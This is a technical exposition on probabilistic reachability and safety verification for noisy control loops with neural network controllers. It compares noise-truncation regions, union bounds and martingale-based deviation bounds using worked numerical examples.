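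The last building block is the half-space aᵀw ≤ b, which limits the noise in one direction. Since aᵀw is Gaussian with variance aᵀΣa, the tail mass is Φ(−b/√(aᵀΣa)) in any dimension. A region with flat faces is an intersection of half-spaces, and by the union bound its tail mass is at most the sum of their tail masses. The coordinate box is one such region, with 2n faces. The bound gets looser as the number of faces grows. A zonotope in four dimensions built from twelve vectors can have 440 faces, and sharper ways of computing the Gaussian probability of such a region require much more computation.

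### Matching the shape to the analysis

Four copies of the small loop run side by side for 20 steps, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. In the first version of this example, the machine fails when any of the four states exceeds 0.6 in magnitude. At k = 3, the box and the ellipsoid both reach 0.3 in each coordinate, so the set analysis proceeds as it did for one loop and proves safety for both. The box gives a failure bound of 20 × 1.08 per cent, or about 21.5 per cent. The ellipsoid gives 20 × 6.1 per cent, or 122 per cent, which is useless. Its bound is higher because it excludes noise that the set analysis could have handled.

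Suppose failure depends on the sum of the four states. The box allows all four noise values to be 0.3 at once, so the sum of the states can approach 2.4. Inside the ellipsoid, the four noise values can't all be that large at once. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 and stays within 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an exact analysis shows that the sum of the states stays below 1.2.

The region between two half-space boundaries, |w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄| ≤ 0.6, does better still. It gives the same limit of 1.2 on the sum, with a tail mass of 0.27 per cent per step and 5.4 per cent over the horizon. However, it is unbounded in the other directions, and a network analysis needs bounds on all of the network's inputs. Intersecting the region with a box at 4.5 standard deviations bounds it in every direction and adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the failure bound.

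The software also limits which regions can be used. Interval arithmetic stores only coordinate ranges, so it encloses any region in an axis-aligned box. Zonotope tools can represent the whitened box exactly, because it is a zonotope whose n generator vectors are the columns of kL. Adding it to another zonotope is also exact, but adds n generator vectors at every step. Star sets accept half-spaces directly. A tool that propagates linear bounds in the noise can use a box or an ellipsoid, because the maximum of aᵀw has a closed form for both. This maximum is kΣ|aᵢ|σᵢ for the coordinate box and k√(aᵀΣa) for the ellipsoid.

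Ellipsoids have a drawback of their own in a loop. The set at the next step is a sum of sets (the propagated states plus the noise), and the sum of two ellipsoids generally isn't an ellipsoid. For ellipsoids with matrices P and Q, a standard enclosure of the sum has the matrix

(1 + 1/τ)P + (1 + τ)Q,

where any τ > 0 is sound. Take two ellipses with half-axes of 2 and 1, one lying flat and one upright. Their sum reaches exactly 3 along each axis, but the smallest enclosure from this formula is a circle of radius 3.16. That is a loss of 5 per cent along the axes in one addition, and losses compound over a horizon. The safety filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues makes two such enclosures per step in its theoretical version. The first adds the noise and the second adds the error from treating the dynamics as linear.

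For an interval tool, choosing a box directly gives a smaller box than computing the chi-square ellipsoid and then enclosing it. The box around an ellipsoid of size k has half-widths kσᵢ. For a budget of 0.1 per cent in four dimensions, this box extends to 4.30 standard deviations, whereas a box chosen directly extends to 3.66. The larger box excludes only about 0.007 per cent of the noise, so more than nine-tenths of the 0.1 per cent that the analyst adds to the failure bound is unnecessary.

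The waste grows with dimension, because the ellipsoid's size grows roughly like √n and the box's only like √(2 log n). With 100 independent coordinates and a budget of 0.1 per cent, the box needs 4.42 standard deviations and the ellipsoid 12.2. An interval analysis should therefore use the box formula directly instead of enclosing an ellipsoid in a box. If the ellipsoid is already computed and can't be changed, the analyst can at least count only the probability outside the box that the tool used, which is smaller than the probability outside the ellipsoid.

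### A confidence ellipsoid pushed through a network

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) is an early example of this approach for neural networks. It applies the truncation argument to a single draw of a random vector X, the input to a network f, with no feedback loop or time steps. The goal is a lower bound on the probability that f(X) lies in a safe set. Fazlyab and colleagues choose an ellipsoid that contains X with probability at least p, then compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in that ellipsoid. If the safe set contains all of these outputs, f(X) is safe with probability at least p.

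The hard part is enclosing the image of an ellipsoid under ReLUs. For a ReLU with input x and output y = max(0, x), three conditions describe the function exactly:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y² = xy.

The last condition requires y to be either 0 or x, and the other two ensure that it is the larger. Every pair of neurons i and j also satisfies (yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ), because the output of a ReLU never changes faster than its input.

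All of these conditions are linear or quadratic, and so is the condition for lying in an ellipsoid. The method multiplies each condition by a weight and adds them to a weighted expression that is nonnegative for every input in the input ellipsoid. It then looks for an output ellipsoid whose quadratic expression, added to this sum, gives a total that is never positive. For any input in the input ellipsoid, the weighted sum is nonnegative, so the output expression can't be positive and the output must lie in the output ellipsoid. Finding the weights and the smallest such output ellipsoid is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers can handle these problems when they are not too large.

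The enclosure is sound but can be loose, even for one neuron. If x lies in [−1, 1], the true range of y is [0, 1], and plain interval arithmetic finds it, but the shortest interval that the conditions above can certify is [−1, 1]. Suppose a fictitious neuron gives (x, y) = (1, 1) half the time and (−1, −1) the other half. The second pair violates y ≥ 0, but the mixture satisfies every condition on average, so a fixed weighted sum of the conditions can't rule it out. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a way to tighten the relaxation when some neurons are known to be always active or always inactive, but it doesn't help when a neuron's input range straddles zero, as it does here. The method is useful because it keeps the links between neurons and between coordinates, which interval arithmetic discards.

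The experiment was small, using networks with two inputs, two outputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and random weights. The input was Gaussian with variances 1 and 2. The method computed 95 per cent output ellipsoids, which the paper plots with 10,000 sampled outputs. The paper leaves closed loops for later work.

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of quadratic conditions to enclose the reachable sets of linear plants with neural controllers, and certified a quadrotor example over a finite horizon. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) extended the covering ellipsoid to networks with several inputs, each in its own ellipsoid, for use in fault detection. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) used linear programs instead of semidefinite programs and split the set of inputs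 into pieces. It reported sets ten times tighter than an earlier method's in half the computing time, and allowed for both process and measurement noise. Linear programs work naturally with flat-faced regions, so the chi-square ellipsoid is no longer the obvious starting point for truncation.

### Noise known only by its mean and covariance

Fazlyab and colleagues also give a region for noise that need not be Gaussian. Whatever the distribution, the average of wᵀΣ⁻¹w is n, provided that the mean is zero and the covariance is Σ. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The ellipsoid

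wᵀΣ⁻¹w ≤ n/(1 − p)

therefore contains the noise with probability at least p. This is a Chebyshev region, after the inequality for one variable that it generalises.

The region becomes very large at the small probabilities that safety requires. To exclude 0.1 per cent in four dimensions, it has to extend to √4000, or 63.2, standard deviations.

| Region in four dimensions | What it assumes about the noise | Noise excluded at size 3 | Size needed to exclude 0.1% |
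| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitened box | Gaussian | 1.1% | 3.66 |
| Chi-square ellipsoid | Gaussian | 6.1% | 4.30 |
| Norm-concentration ellipsoid | Sub-Gaussian | at most 42% | 5.02 |
| Chebyshev ellipsoid | Mean and covariance only | at most 44% | 63.2 |

A better proof can't shrink the Chebyshev region. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) describes the worst-case distribution, in which the noise is zero most of the time and otherwise lands on a sphere of fixed radius. Noise that is zero in 99.9 per cent of steps and jumps 63.2 standard deviations in the rest has exactly the required covariance, and any smaller ellipsoid of the same shape would contain none of the jumps.

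Kishida replaces the confidence level with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases, and takes its largest value over all distributions with the given mean and covariance. For a scaled ellipsoid, the bound is n/ε, which gives the Chebyshev region with ε in place of 1 − p. The two methods produced identical sets in a two-state control loop. Kishida's method has the advantage of also working for regions with flat faces.

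Another of Kishida's experiments shows that the covariance gives little information about the tails. A network that recognised handwritten digits received random inputs with the mean and covariance of the images labelled "6". It classified every Gaussian input correctly but misclassified 5.7 per cent of the inputs drawn from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

The same ordering appears in a single direction. For a one-sided tail mass δ of 0.1 per cent, Gaussian noise needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. The sub-Gaussian margin √(2 log(1/δ)) is 3.72, and Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided counterpart of Chebyshev's, gives √((1 − δ)/δ), or 31.6. Moussa and colleagues also found the Cantelli margin particularly conservative at small δ in a simulated three-state system with randomly varying coefficients. Assuming only sub-Gaussian tails thus widens the margin by about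 a fifth and covers noise that isn't quite Gaussian, whereas assuming nothing about the tails usually makes truncation impractical.

### Dividing a failure budget

So far each region has covered a single step. An engineer usually starts from a total budget δ for the whole horizon and divides it. With n coordinates and T steps there are nT chances for a noise value to fall outside, and the simplest rule gives each the same share, δ/(nT). (Unequal shares can do better when some steps or coordinates matter more.) The truncation level then solves

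2(1 − Φ(k)) = δ/(nT).

The left side is at most exp(−k²/2), so it is always enough to take

k = √(2 log(nT/δ)).

For n = 4, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 5.08, and the exact value is 4.71. For δ = 0.000001, the formula gives 6.29, and the exact value is 5.96. The formula slightly overestimates the exact value in both cases, and the relative difference shrinks as δ decreases.

| Coordinates n | Steps T | k for δ = 0.001 | k for δ = 0.000001 |
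| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 4.06 | 5.45 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.71 | 5.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.33 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5.57 | 6.67 |

The logarithm and the square root make k grow very slowly. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 adds less than one standard deviation to k, and cutting the allowed failure probability by a factor of 1,000 adds about one and a quarter. For a box, dimension and time have the same effect on k because they enter the formula only as the product nT.

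The dimension n and the number of time steps T affect the size of an ellipsoid differently. The budget δ is divided only among the time steps, so each ellipsoid gets δ/T. Its size is at most √n + √(2 log(T/δ)), where n is outside the logarithm. For n = 4 and T = 100, the exact size is 5.34 standard deviations at δ = 0.001 and 6.56 at δ = 0.000001. A Chebyshev region has size √(nT/δ), which uses the same ratio as the box formula but without the logarithm. For the same n and T, that is 632 standard deviations at δ = 0.001 and 20,000 at δ = 0.000001.

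Even though k grows slowly, it can become too large for the set analysis. In the small loop, the computed half-width approaches 2kσ = 0.2k and the loop is unsafe beyond 0.6, so the analysis succeeds at k = 3 and fails at any noticeably larger value. A budget of 0.1 per cent over 20 steps requires k = 4.06. The computed half-width then reaches 0.81 and the result is inconclusive, even though the true failure probability is far below the budget.

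### What the union bound costs

The division above relies on the union bound, which was only slightly above the exact value for the small loop's independent draws. In general, if the tail masses of independent draws add up to a small sum S, the probability that at least one draw falls outside its region is close to S − S²/2, so the union bound, S, overstates it by a fraction of about S/2.

When the union bound is 0.1 per cent, the exact failure probability is 0.09995 per cent. When the bound is 10 per cent, the exact probability is about 9.5 per cent. In the example with four loops at k = 3, the union bound over all 80 noise values is 21.6 per cent and the exact probability is 19.4 per cent. The difference becomes large only when the bound is near or above 100 per cent, and a failure bound that high is of little use. The effect on the region is even smaller: for n = 4, T = 100 and δ = 0.001,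 using the exact product instead of the union bound changes k by about 0.0001.

Dependence can increase the waste, because the tail probabilities of noise values that tend to be extreme together are counted separately. If the four coordinates were always equal, one tail probability would cover all four, and k could fall from 4.71 to 4.42. If all 400 values in the run were the same draw, k = 3.29 would be enough. But to use these smaller regions, the analyst would have to know the dependence and trust it.

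The small loop's 5.4 per cent bound is therefore loose almost entirely because the analysis treats the noise left inside the regions as if an adversary chose it.

### One union over the noise, or a second over the states

Liu and colleagues warn that union bounds can be conservative over long horizons. This warning still holds, because it concerns a union over the correlated states, not over the noise. Truncation needs no union over the states, since dividing δ by T already covers the whole run.

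Each probabilistic reachable set covers a single time step, so a guarantee over many steps must account for the chance of failure at each one, as Kousik notes. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* replaces the Gaussian disturbance with an ellipsoid of probability p and concludes that the state at a given step lies in its computed set with probability at least p. A guarantee for a whole landing would have to add up 1 − p over all the steps.

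In the small loop the state's standard deviation levels off at 0.1155, so a 99.9 per cent set for one step is the interval from −0.38 to 0.38. For the sets to hold at all 20 steps together with 99.9 per cent probability, the second union bound allots each step a failure probability of 0.00005. This widens the interval to ±0.47, which is still within the limit of 0.6. Here the step-by-step sets prove safety at a total failure probability for which truncation does not, because they are computed from the distribution of the state and don't assume that every large draw pushes the state in the same direction.

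For nonlinear systems, Liu and colleagues bound the whole trajectory by replacing log(1/δ) with log(T/δ) in their formula for the distance between noisy and noise-free trajectories. With n = 4, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, this raises the multiplier on the standard deviation from 5.02 to 5.98, making the bound 19 per cent wider.

Continuous time has infinitely many moments, so a finite sum over them cannot bound the whole path. The 2025 paper instead tracks a quantity whose expected growth is limited at every moment, and uses Doob's inequality to bound the probability that this quantity ever exceeds a given level. If the system neither damps nor amplifies deviations, the resulting bound for the entire path is the same as the bound for its final moment alone. If the system damps deviations, as the small loop does, the bound becomes very loose at early times. In that case, Liu and colleagues cut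 the horizon into short intervals, apply the argument within each, and join the intervals with a union bound. This makes the result tighter, because the union bound adds only a term of order √(log N) for N intervals, while the division into intervals removes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

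## The cost of treating the retained noise as an adversary

After truncation, the set analysis no longer uses probability. It has to cover every noise sequence inside the confidence regions, including the one an adversary would choose, with the largest allowed disturbance in the most harmful direction at every step. Random noise almost never does this. In the small loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), five draws of exactly 0.3 take the state from zero to 0.58, but the probability that five draws in a row exceed even 0.2 is about six in a billion.

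Independent noise draws tend to cancel, because some push the state up and others push it down. In their 2024 paper on probabilistic reachability, Liu and colleagues calculate how much looser a bound is when it ignores this cancellation, and derive a bound that uses it.

### Adding sizes or adding variances

The comparison uses the stretching factor L from the earlier argument, known as the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. If F(x) = f(x, π(x)) is the state that would follow x without noise, then

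‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Let z(t) be the noise-free trajectory from the same starting state, and let v(t) = x(t) − z(t) be the deviation from it. Then

v(t+1) = β(t) + w(t), with β(t) = F(x(t)) − F(z(t)) and ‖β(t)‖ ≤ L‖v(t)‖.

A worst-case analysis adds lengths. If no noise vector is longer than b, then

‖v(t)‖ ≤ b(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = b(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1).

For random noise it is better to work with squares:

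‖v(t+1)‖² = ‖β(t)‖² + 2⟨β(t), w(t)⟩ + ‖w(t)‖².

The middle term is positive when the noise pushes the state further from the noise-free trajectory and negative when it pushes the state back. It averages to zero, because w(t) has mean zero and is independent of everything that happened before step t. The average of ‖v(t)‖² is therefore at most nΨ(t), where

Ψ(t) = σ²(1 + L² + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) = σ²(L²ᵗ − 1)/(L² − 1).

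In the worst case, the sizes of the disturbances add up, whereas for random noise the variances add up. At L = 1, the worst-case deviation after t steps is therefore t times the size of one disturbance, while the typical deviation is √t times that size. After 100 steps, these factors are 100 and 10.

| L | Sizes added over 100 steps | Variances added over 100 steps, square root | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
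| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 138,000 | 30,100 | 4.6 |

The ratio keeps growing with time only at L = 1. For any other L, it levels off at √((1 + L)/|1 − L|). Disturbances cancel little when L is small, because the loop quickly damps the old ones and few remain, or when L is large, because the loop amplifies the earliest ones so much that they outweigh all the later ones.

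Liu and colleagues state both results as bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ at a given step t. With truncation, the bound is

‖v(t)‖ ≤ σ · (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) · √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(t/δ)),

and without truncation it is

‖v(t)‖ ≤ √Ψ(t) · √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)).

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ come from the norm-concentration inequality for a single noise vector. The second bound is never larger than the first.

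### From an average to a small probability

The average of ‖v(t)‖² is easy to bound, but that bound only loosely limits rare, large deviations. By Markov's inequality, the deviation exceeds √(nΨ(t)/δ) with probability at most δ. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1, this radius is 1,000 times √Ψ(t), whereas a Gaussian with variance Ψ(t) stays within 4.9 standard deviations with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) attributes the large radius to relying on the second moment. Chebyshev regions are large for the same reason.

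The usual remedy is to average an exponential, which grows much faster than a square and so gives more weight to large values. For a unit vector ℓ and a number λ > 0, the moment generating function of v is the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩). If this average is small for every ℓ, large deviations are very unlikely in every direction.

This works for linear loops but not for nonlinear ones. The Lipschitz constant limits the length of β(t) but not its direction, so the loop may turn a deviation v towards ℓ and increase ⟨ℓ, v⟩ without making v longer. A nonlinear loop also generally shifts the mean of x(t) away from z(t), so the deviation doesn't have mean zero.

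Jafarpour and colleagues get around both problems with the averaged moment generating function, which other researchers had introduced to study random sampling algorithms. It uses the function

Φ(v) = the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) over all unit vectors ℓ,

and then averages Φ(v) over the random deviation v. Because Φ treats all directions alike, it depends only on the length of v, and it increases with that length. In one dimension there are just two unit vectors, +1 and −1, and Φ(v) = cosh(λv). In three dimensions Φ(v) = sinh(λ‖v‖)/(λ‖v‖).

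For a loop with L = 1, the proof in discrete time has five steps.

1. The loop turns v(t) into β(t), which is no longer than v(t), so Φ(β(t)) ≤ Φ(v(t)). Any rotation is harmless.
2. The noise then multiplies the average of Φ by at most exp(λ²σ²/2). For each fixed ℓ, exp(λ⟨ℓ, β + w⟩) is the product of exp(λ⟨ℓ, β⟩) and exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩), and the definition of sub-Gaussian noise bounds the average of the second factor by exp(λ²σ²/2).
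3. The deviation starts at zero, where Φ = 1. After t steps the average of Φ(v(t)) is therefore at most exp(λ²σ²t/2).
4. Markov's inequality, now applied to Φ instead of the square, bounds the probability of a deviation longer than r by exp(λ²σ²t/2) divided by the value of Φ at length r.
5. In one dimension, Φ at length r is at least exp(λr)/2. Choosing λ = r/(σ²t) gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²t)).

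The exponents in the third step add up to σ²t, which is the variance of a sum of t independent draws, although the loop may be nonlinear. For other values of L, dividing the state at step t by Lᵗ produces a loop with Lipschitz constant 1 and noise of changing size. The same steps then give

P(|v(t)| > r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/(2Ψ(t))).

In n dimensions, the last step needs a lower bound on Φ. Liu, Power and Chen (2025), in *A New Proof of Sub-Gaussian Norm Concentration Inequality*, show that Φ(v) ≥ (1 − ε²)^(n/2) exp(ελ‖v‖) for any ε between 0 and 1, which leads to

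P(‖v(t)‖ > r) ≤ (1 − ε²)^(−n/2) exp(−ε²r²/(2Ψ(t))).

The older constants in the 2024 papers come from an argument that covers the unit sphere with a finite collection of directions, bounds the deviation along each one and applies the union bound. The collection may contain (1 + 2/ε)ⁿ directions, and the union bound multiplies the probability bound for one direction by that number. The new proof avoids this factor by averaging over directions.

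Liu and colleagues call their deviation bound tight, meaning that no bound with a better dependence on n and δ can hold for every loop with the same L and σ. This is because the deviation can be exactly Gaussian with variance Ψ(t) in every direction, as it is in a linear loop where F multiplies every deviation by L and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. The constants can still improve, as they did in 2025. A particular loop may also stay much closer to its noise-free trajectory than the bound guarantees, for example if it stretches distances by L only in a small part of the state space.

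### Enlarging the noise-free reachable set

A deviation bound compares one noisy trajectory with its noise-free counterpart, but a safety proof has to cover all starting states. Liu and colleagues first use any existing tool to compute an over-approximation of the noise-free reachable set, which covers the uncertain starting state and any disturbances that really are bounded. They then add a ball of radius r(t) around every point in the set. At step t, each noise-free trajectory is in the original set, and its noisy counterpart is within r(t) of it with probability at least 1 − δ, so the enlarged set is a probabilistic reachable set for that step.

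It is often simpler to leave the reachable set unchanged and shrink the safe set by r(t), which Liu and colleagues call set erosion. The loop is then safe with the stated probability if the noise-free reachable sets stay inside the shrunken safe sets. The two checks are equivalent, but shrinking the safe set lets engineers use tools that never compute a reachable set. In one example, a program found a barrier function, which separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones, for a unicycle among three obstacles.

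Handling the noise separately also tightens the computed bounds on a neural controller, because the network analysis runs only on the noise-free states. Its input ranges are therefore narrower than with truncated noise, so fewer ReLUs have ranges that straddle zero.

A union bound over the steps extends the guarantee to the whole trajectory but replaces log(1/δ) with log(T/δ). In the 2025 paper on probabilistic tubes, Liu and colleagues avoid the extra log T at L = 1 by applying Doob's inequality to Φ(v(t)). The average of Φ grows by a factor of at most exp(λ²σ²/2) per step, so multiplying Φ(v(t)) by exp(λ²σ²(T − t)/2) gives a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever exceeds a level M is at most its starting value divided by M. The starting value here is exp(λ²σ²T/2),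 which also appears in the bound for the last step alone, so the bound for the whole trajectory is no larger than the bound for its last step.

In one dimension with L = 1, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, this tube has a constant radius of 39.0σ. The union bound gives a tube whose radius grows with √t and reaches 49.4σ at step 100. The union-bound tube is narrower up to step 62 and wider afterwards, so the better choice depends on when the trajectory comes closest to the unsafe set.

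For other values of L, the tube's radius at step t is L⁻⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾ times its radius at the last step. (The discrete-time formula printed in the paper is smaller by a factor of L, which can't be right for L < 1 because the deviation after one step is w(0), whatever L is.) In the small loop, where L = 0.5 and T = 20, the tube would be more than 500,000 times as wide at the first step as at the last. When Liu and colleagues split the horizon to avoid this problem, windows of 19 steps worked best at L = 0.9999, and windows of a single step, which amount to the plain union bound, worked best at L = 0.99. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* has since used the same tools to plan motions that must meet timed requirements.

 

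The 2025 and 2026 papers both call the tracked quantity an affine martingale because its expected next value is at most a multiple of its current value plus a constant.

### The small loop without truncation

The small loop starts at zero, so its noise-free trajectory stays at zero and the deviation is the state itself. With L = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, Ψ(t) never exceeds 0.01333 (0.1155²). The loop fails when the deviation exceeds 0.6, and the square of this threshold divided by the limit on Ψ(t) is 0.6²/0.01333 = 27. Putting this ratio into each bound and multiplying by 20, for the union over the steps, gives the following results.

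| Method | Bound on failure over 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Second moment and Markov's inequality | 74% |
| Truncation at k = 3 | 5.4% |
| Deviation bound, 2024 constants with ε = 0.04 | 0.40% |
| Deviation bound, 2025 constants with the best ε | 0.023% |
| Deviation bound, one-dimensional constants | 0.0055% |
| Exact Gaussian distribution of each state | 0.0004% |

The generic 2024 formula is looser than the one-dimensional version by a factor of 73, mostly because of how it accounts for directions. At ε = 0.04 it multiplies the probability by 1 + 2/0.04 = 51 to cover them, although a line has only two. Liu and colleagues recommend the one-dimensional constants for loops with a single state. The last row is available only because the loop is linear and its noise is Gaussian.

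Even the loosest of the three deviation bounds is about 13 times smaller than the truncation bound. The reason lies in the exponents. Consider a loop x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t) with a gain a between 0 and 1, which is unsafe when |x| exceeds R. Over a long horizon, the set analysis allows the state to reach kσ/(1 − a), so the largest usable truncation level is k = R(1 − a)/σ. The tail mass then shrinks roughly like

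exp(−k²/2) = exp(−R²(1 − a)²/(2σ²)).

The state's actual variance levels off at σ²/(1 − a²), so the probability that it exceeds R at a given step shrinks roughly like

exp(−R²(1 − a²)/(2σ²)).

The second exponent is larger by a factor of (1 − a²)/(1 − a)² = (1 + a)/(1 − a). In the small loop, this factor is 3 and the exponents are 4.5 and 13.5, so truncation gives the cube root of the true failure probability, ignoring the less important terms outside the exponential. The factor does not depend on R or σ. It is 19 at a = 0.9 and 199 at a = 0.99. At a = 0, each state contains only the latest draw and the two exponents are equal. For a loop that overcorrects, |a| replaces a in the factor.

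### What the experiments show

Liu and colleagues tested their deviation bound on a linear system with two states, L = 0.93 and noise of variance 0.2. All 5,000 simulated trajectories stayed within the bound for δ = 0.001. With the paper's settings, the formulas give a radius of 6.4 for the deviation bound at step 15 and 26 for the worst-case bound. The exact radius that contains 99.9 per cent of the trajectories at that step is 4.3. In a second test, the team simulated ten million trajectories for each choice of n and δ. The square of the simulated radius grew linearly with n and with log(1/δ), as the theory predicts.

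Liu and colleagues studied the system x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + w(t) with noise of variance 0.001, which allows a similar comparison. Their bound on the failure probability was close to the result of three million simulations and much lower than an earlier bound based on barrier functions. Their formula guarantees safety over 100 steps with probability 99.9 per cent if the safe interval is at least ±1.03. With truncated noise and an exact set analysis, the interval must be at least ±8.9 for the same guarantee.

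The nonlinear experiments support the method less directly. In one, a simulated fixed-wing drone follows a straight line for 200 steps under bounded wind and Gaussian noise. All 2,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the sets computed for δ = 0.0001. But the team estimated the drone's Lipschitz constants from simulations, so the stated probability is not proven for these sets. In the 2025 paper, a unicycle avoided three obstacles in all 5,000 simulated runs, as expected from the tube computed for δ = 0.001. The noise-free reachable sets in that example came from a sampling method, so the proof is incomplete there too.

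The clearest practical gain was in controller design. Liu and colleagues started with an existing predictive controller for a chain of three blocks joined by springs and dampers. Its safety margin, based on Markov's inequality, left no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the new tube, the controller worked at δ = 0.002 and met the safety limits in all 3,000 simulated runs. If the true failure probability had been 0.002, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about one in 400.

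(Both papers report ε = 1/16 in their experiments. In the 2024 formula this makes ε₂ about 2.3, but in the 2025 formula, where ε should be close to 1, it makes ε₂ equal to 512. The plotted tubes in the 2025 paper presumably use the older convention, and anyone who applies the newer formula should choose ε afresh.)

### Random gains

All these bounds assume that the noise is added to the state. In many machines the strength of the response also varies, for example because a motor delivers slightly more or less force than commanded. Moussa and colleagues study linear systems x(t+1) = A(t)x(t) + w(t) in which the matrix A(t) is random but bounded and the added noise w(t) may be unbounded. Cancellation in w(t) works as before, which leaves the question of how to treat the random matrix.

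Suppose a single gain is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability at each step. A bound that always assumes the worse gain multiplies the variance by 0.49 per step, and the variance levels off at 1.96σ². On average, the variance is multiplied by (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29 and levels off at 1.41σ². The average describes typical behaviour better, but a run of high gains can push the variance above the average, so the state has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the average variance.

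Moussa and colleagues develop both a worst-case bound and an average-based bound. The worst-case bound keeps the state sub-Gaussian, and its safety margin grows like √log(1/δ) as the failure probability δ shrinks. The average-based bound treats the state as sub-exponential, meaning that its tails shrink at least as fast as an exponential function of distance, and its margin eventually grows like log(1/δ). At the ninth step of a system with three states, the worst-case margin became the smaller of the two once δ fell below about 0.0045, and safety usually requires such low failure probabilities.

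In the experiment, the worst-case version's margin grew substantially over 60 steps when the tightest available variance matrix was chosen at every step. A cruder rule that used the same variance in all directions kept the margin much smaller, because the smallest matrix at one step doesn't necessarily stay small after the next multiplication.

### When truncation can still win

The experiments of Liu and colleagues include no neural network controllers. The theory covers them, but it requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole closed loop, and a usable one may be hard to obtain. In the small loop, the plant has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to its state, and the network has one of 0.5. Adding them gives L = 1.5, which leaves out the fact that the controller pushes against the deviation. With this value, even the one-dimensional bound exceeds 100 per cent by the fourth step.

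Bounding the slopes inside the loop helps, but may not help enough. The slope of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. If a tool treats the two ReLUs as independent, the slope of the network lies between −1 and 0, and the slope of the loop lies between 0 and 1. With L = 1, the failure bound over 20 steps is 81 per cent. To obtain the true value, L = 0.5, the tool must use the fact that exactly one of the two ReLUs is active at any nonzero state. Truncation with linear bounds on the network gives 5.4 per cent without using this fact, so a precise set analysis can give a tighter failure bound than a deviation bound with a poor Lipschitz constant.

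Some loops have a large Lipschitz constant that no analysis can reduce. Suppose x(t+1) = π(x(t)) + w(t), where the network outputs 2x, clipped to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. Near zero the loop doubles every deviation, so L = 2. With σ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.6, the one-dimensional bound is already 85 per cent at the third step. The noise-free part of the next state never exceeds 0.1, however, so truncation at k = 5 proves safety. The failure probability over 20 steps is then at most 20 × 5.73 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0011 per cent, which is about three times the true value. The set analysis can give a tighter bound because it accounts for saturation, which stops nearby states from separating further, as well as for how fast they separate.

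Measuring deviations with balls causes a related problem. For example, a stable linear loop with two states might update x₁ to 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ to 0.5x₂ before the noise is added. A disturbance in x₂ produces a larger one in x₁ a step later, so L is 2.12 and the deviation bound grows without limit. Jafarpour and colleagues show how to use a weighted distance instead, which turns the balls into ellipsoids. Counting deviations in x₂ four times as heavily reduces L to 0.81 and keeps the bound finite, but noise in x₂ then also counts four times as heavily. If each noise coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the bound allows for a standard deviation of up to 6.8 in x₁, while the true value levels off at 3.6.

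Even with balls, the gain from cancellation can outweigh the loss from their shape. For four independent copies of the small loop, where failure means any state exceeds 0.6, the 2025 constants give a failure bound of 0.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for truncation to a box.

The deviation bound also requires the noise draws to be independent. If a single Gaussian gust lasts for the whole run of the small loop, all twenty draws are equal and can't cancel one another. The state approaches twice the value of the gust, so the loop fails in about 0.27 per cent of runs, which is about 50 times the one-dimensional deviation bound of 0.0055 per cent. The truncation bound of 5.4 per cent still holds because it doesn't require independence.

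A loose bound may be good enough if the safety margin is large. Halving the noise in the small loop to σ = 0.05 allows truncation at k = 6, and the failure bound falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The exact distributions give a bound of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, but few applications would need one that small.

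## Keeping a probability distribution inside the bounded set

The truncation described so far uses the noise distribution only to compute the tail mass. An intermediate approach bounds the noise in the same way but keeps the Gaussian density on the remaining values. If the reachable set touches the unsafe region, the analysis then gives a probability instead of "inconclusive". The first term in the failure bound P(F and G) + P(not G) no longer has to be zero.

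In the small loop, the plain method fails when the noise is cut at five standard deviations, because the computed half-width exceeds 0.6 at the second step. If the density is kept, P(F and G) is at most the sum of the twenty single-step probabilities, 3.7 in a million, because restricting the noise can only remove failing runs. The tails add 20 × 5.73 × 10⁻⁷, or about 11.5 in a million, so the failure bound is 0.0015 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for plain truncation at three standard deviations.

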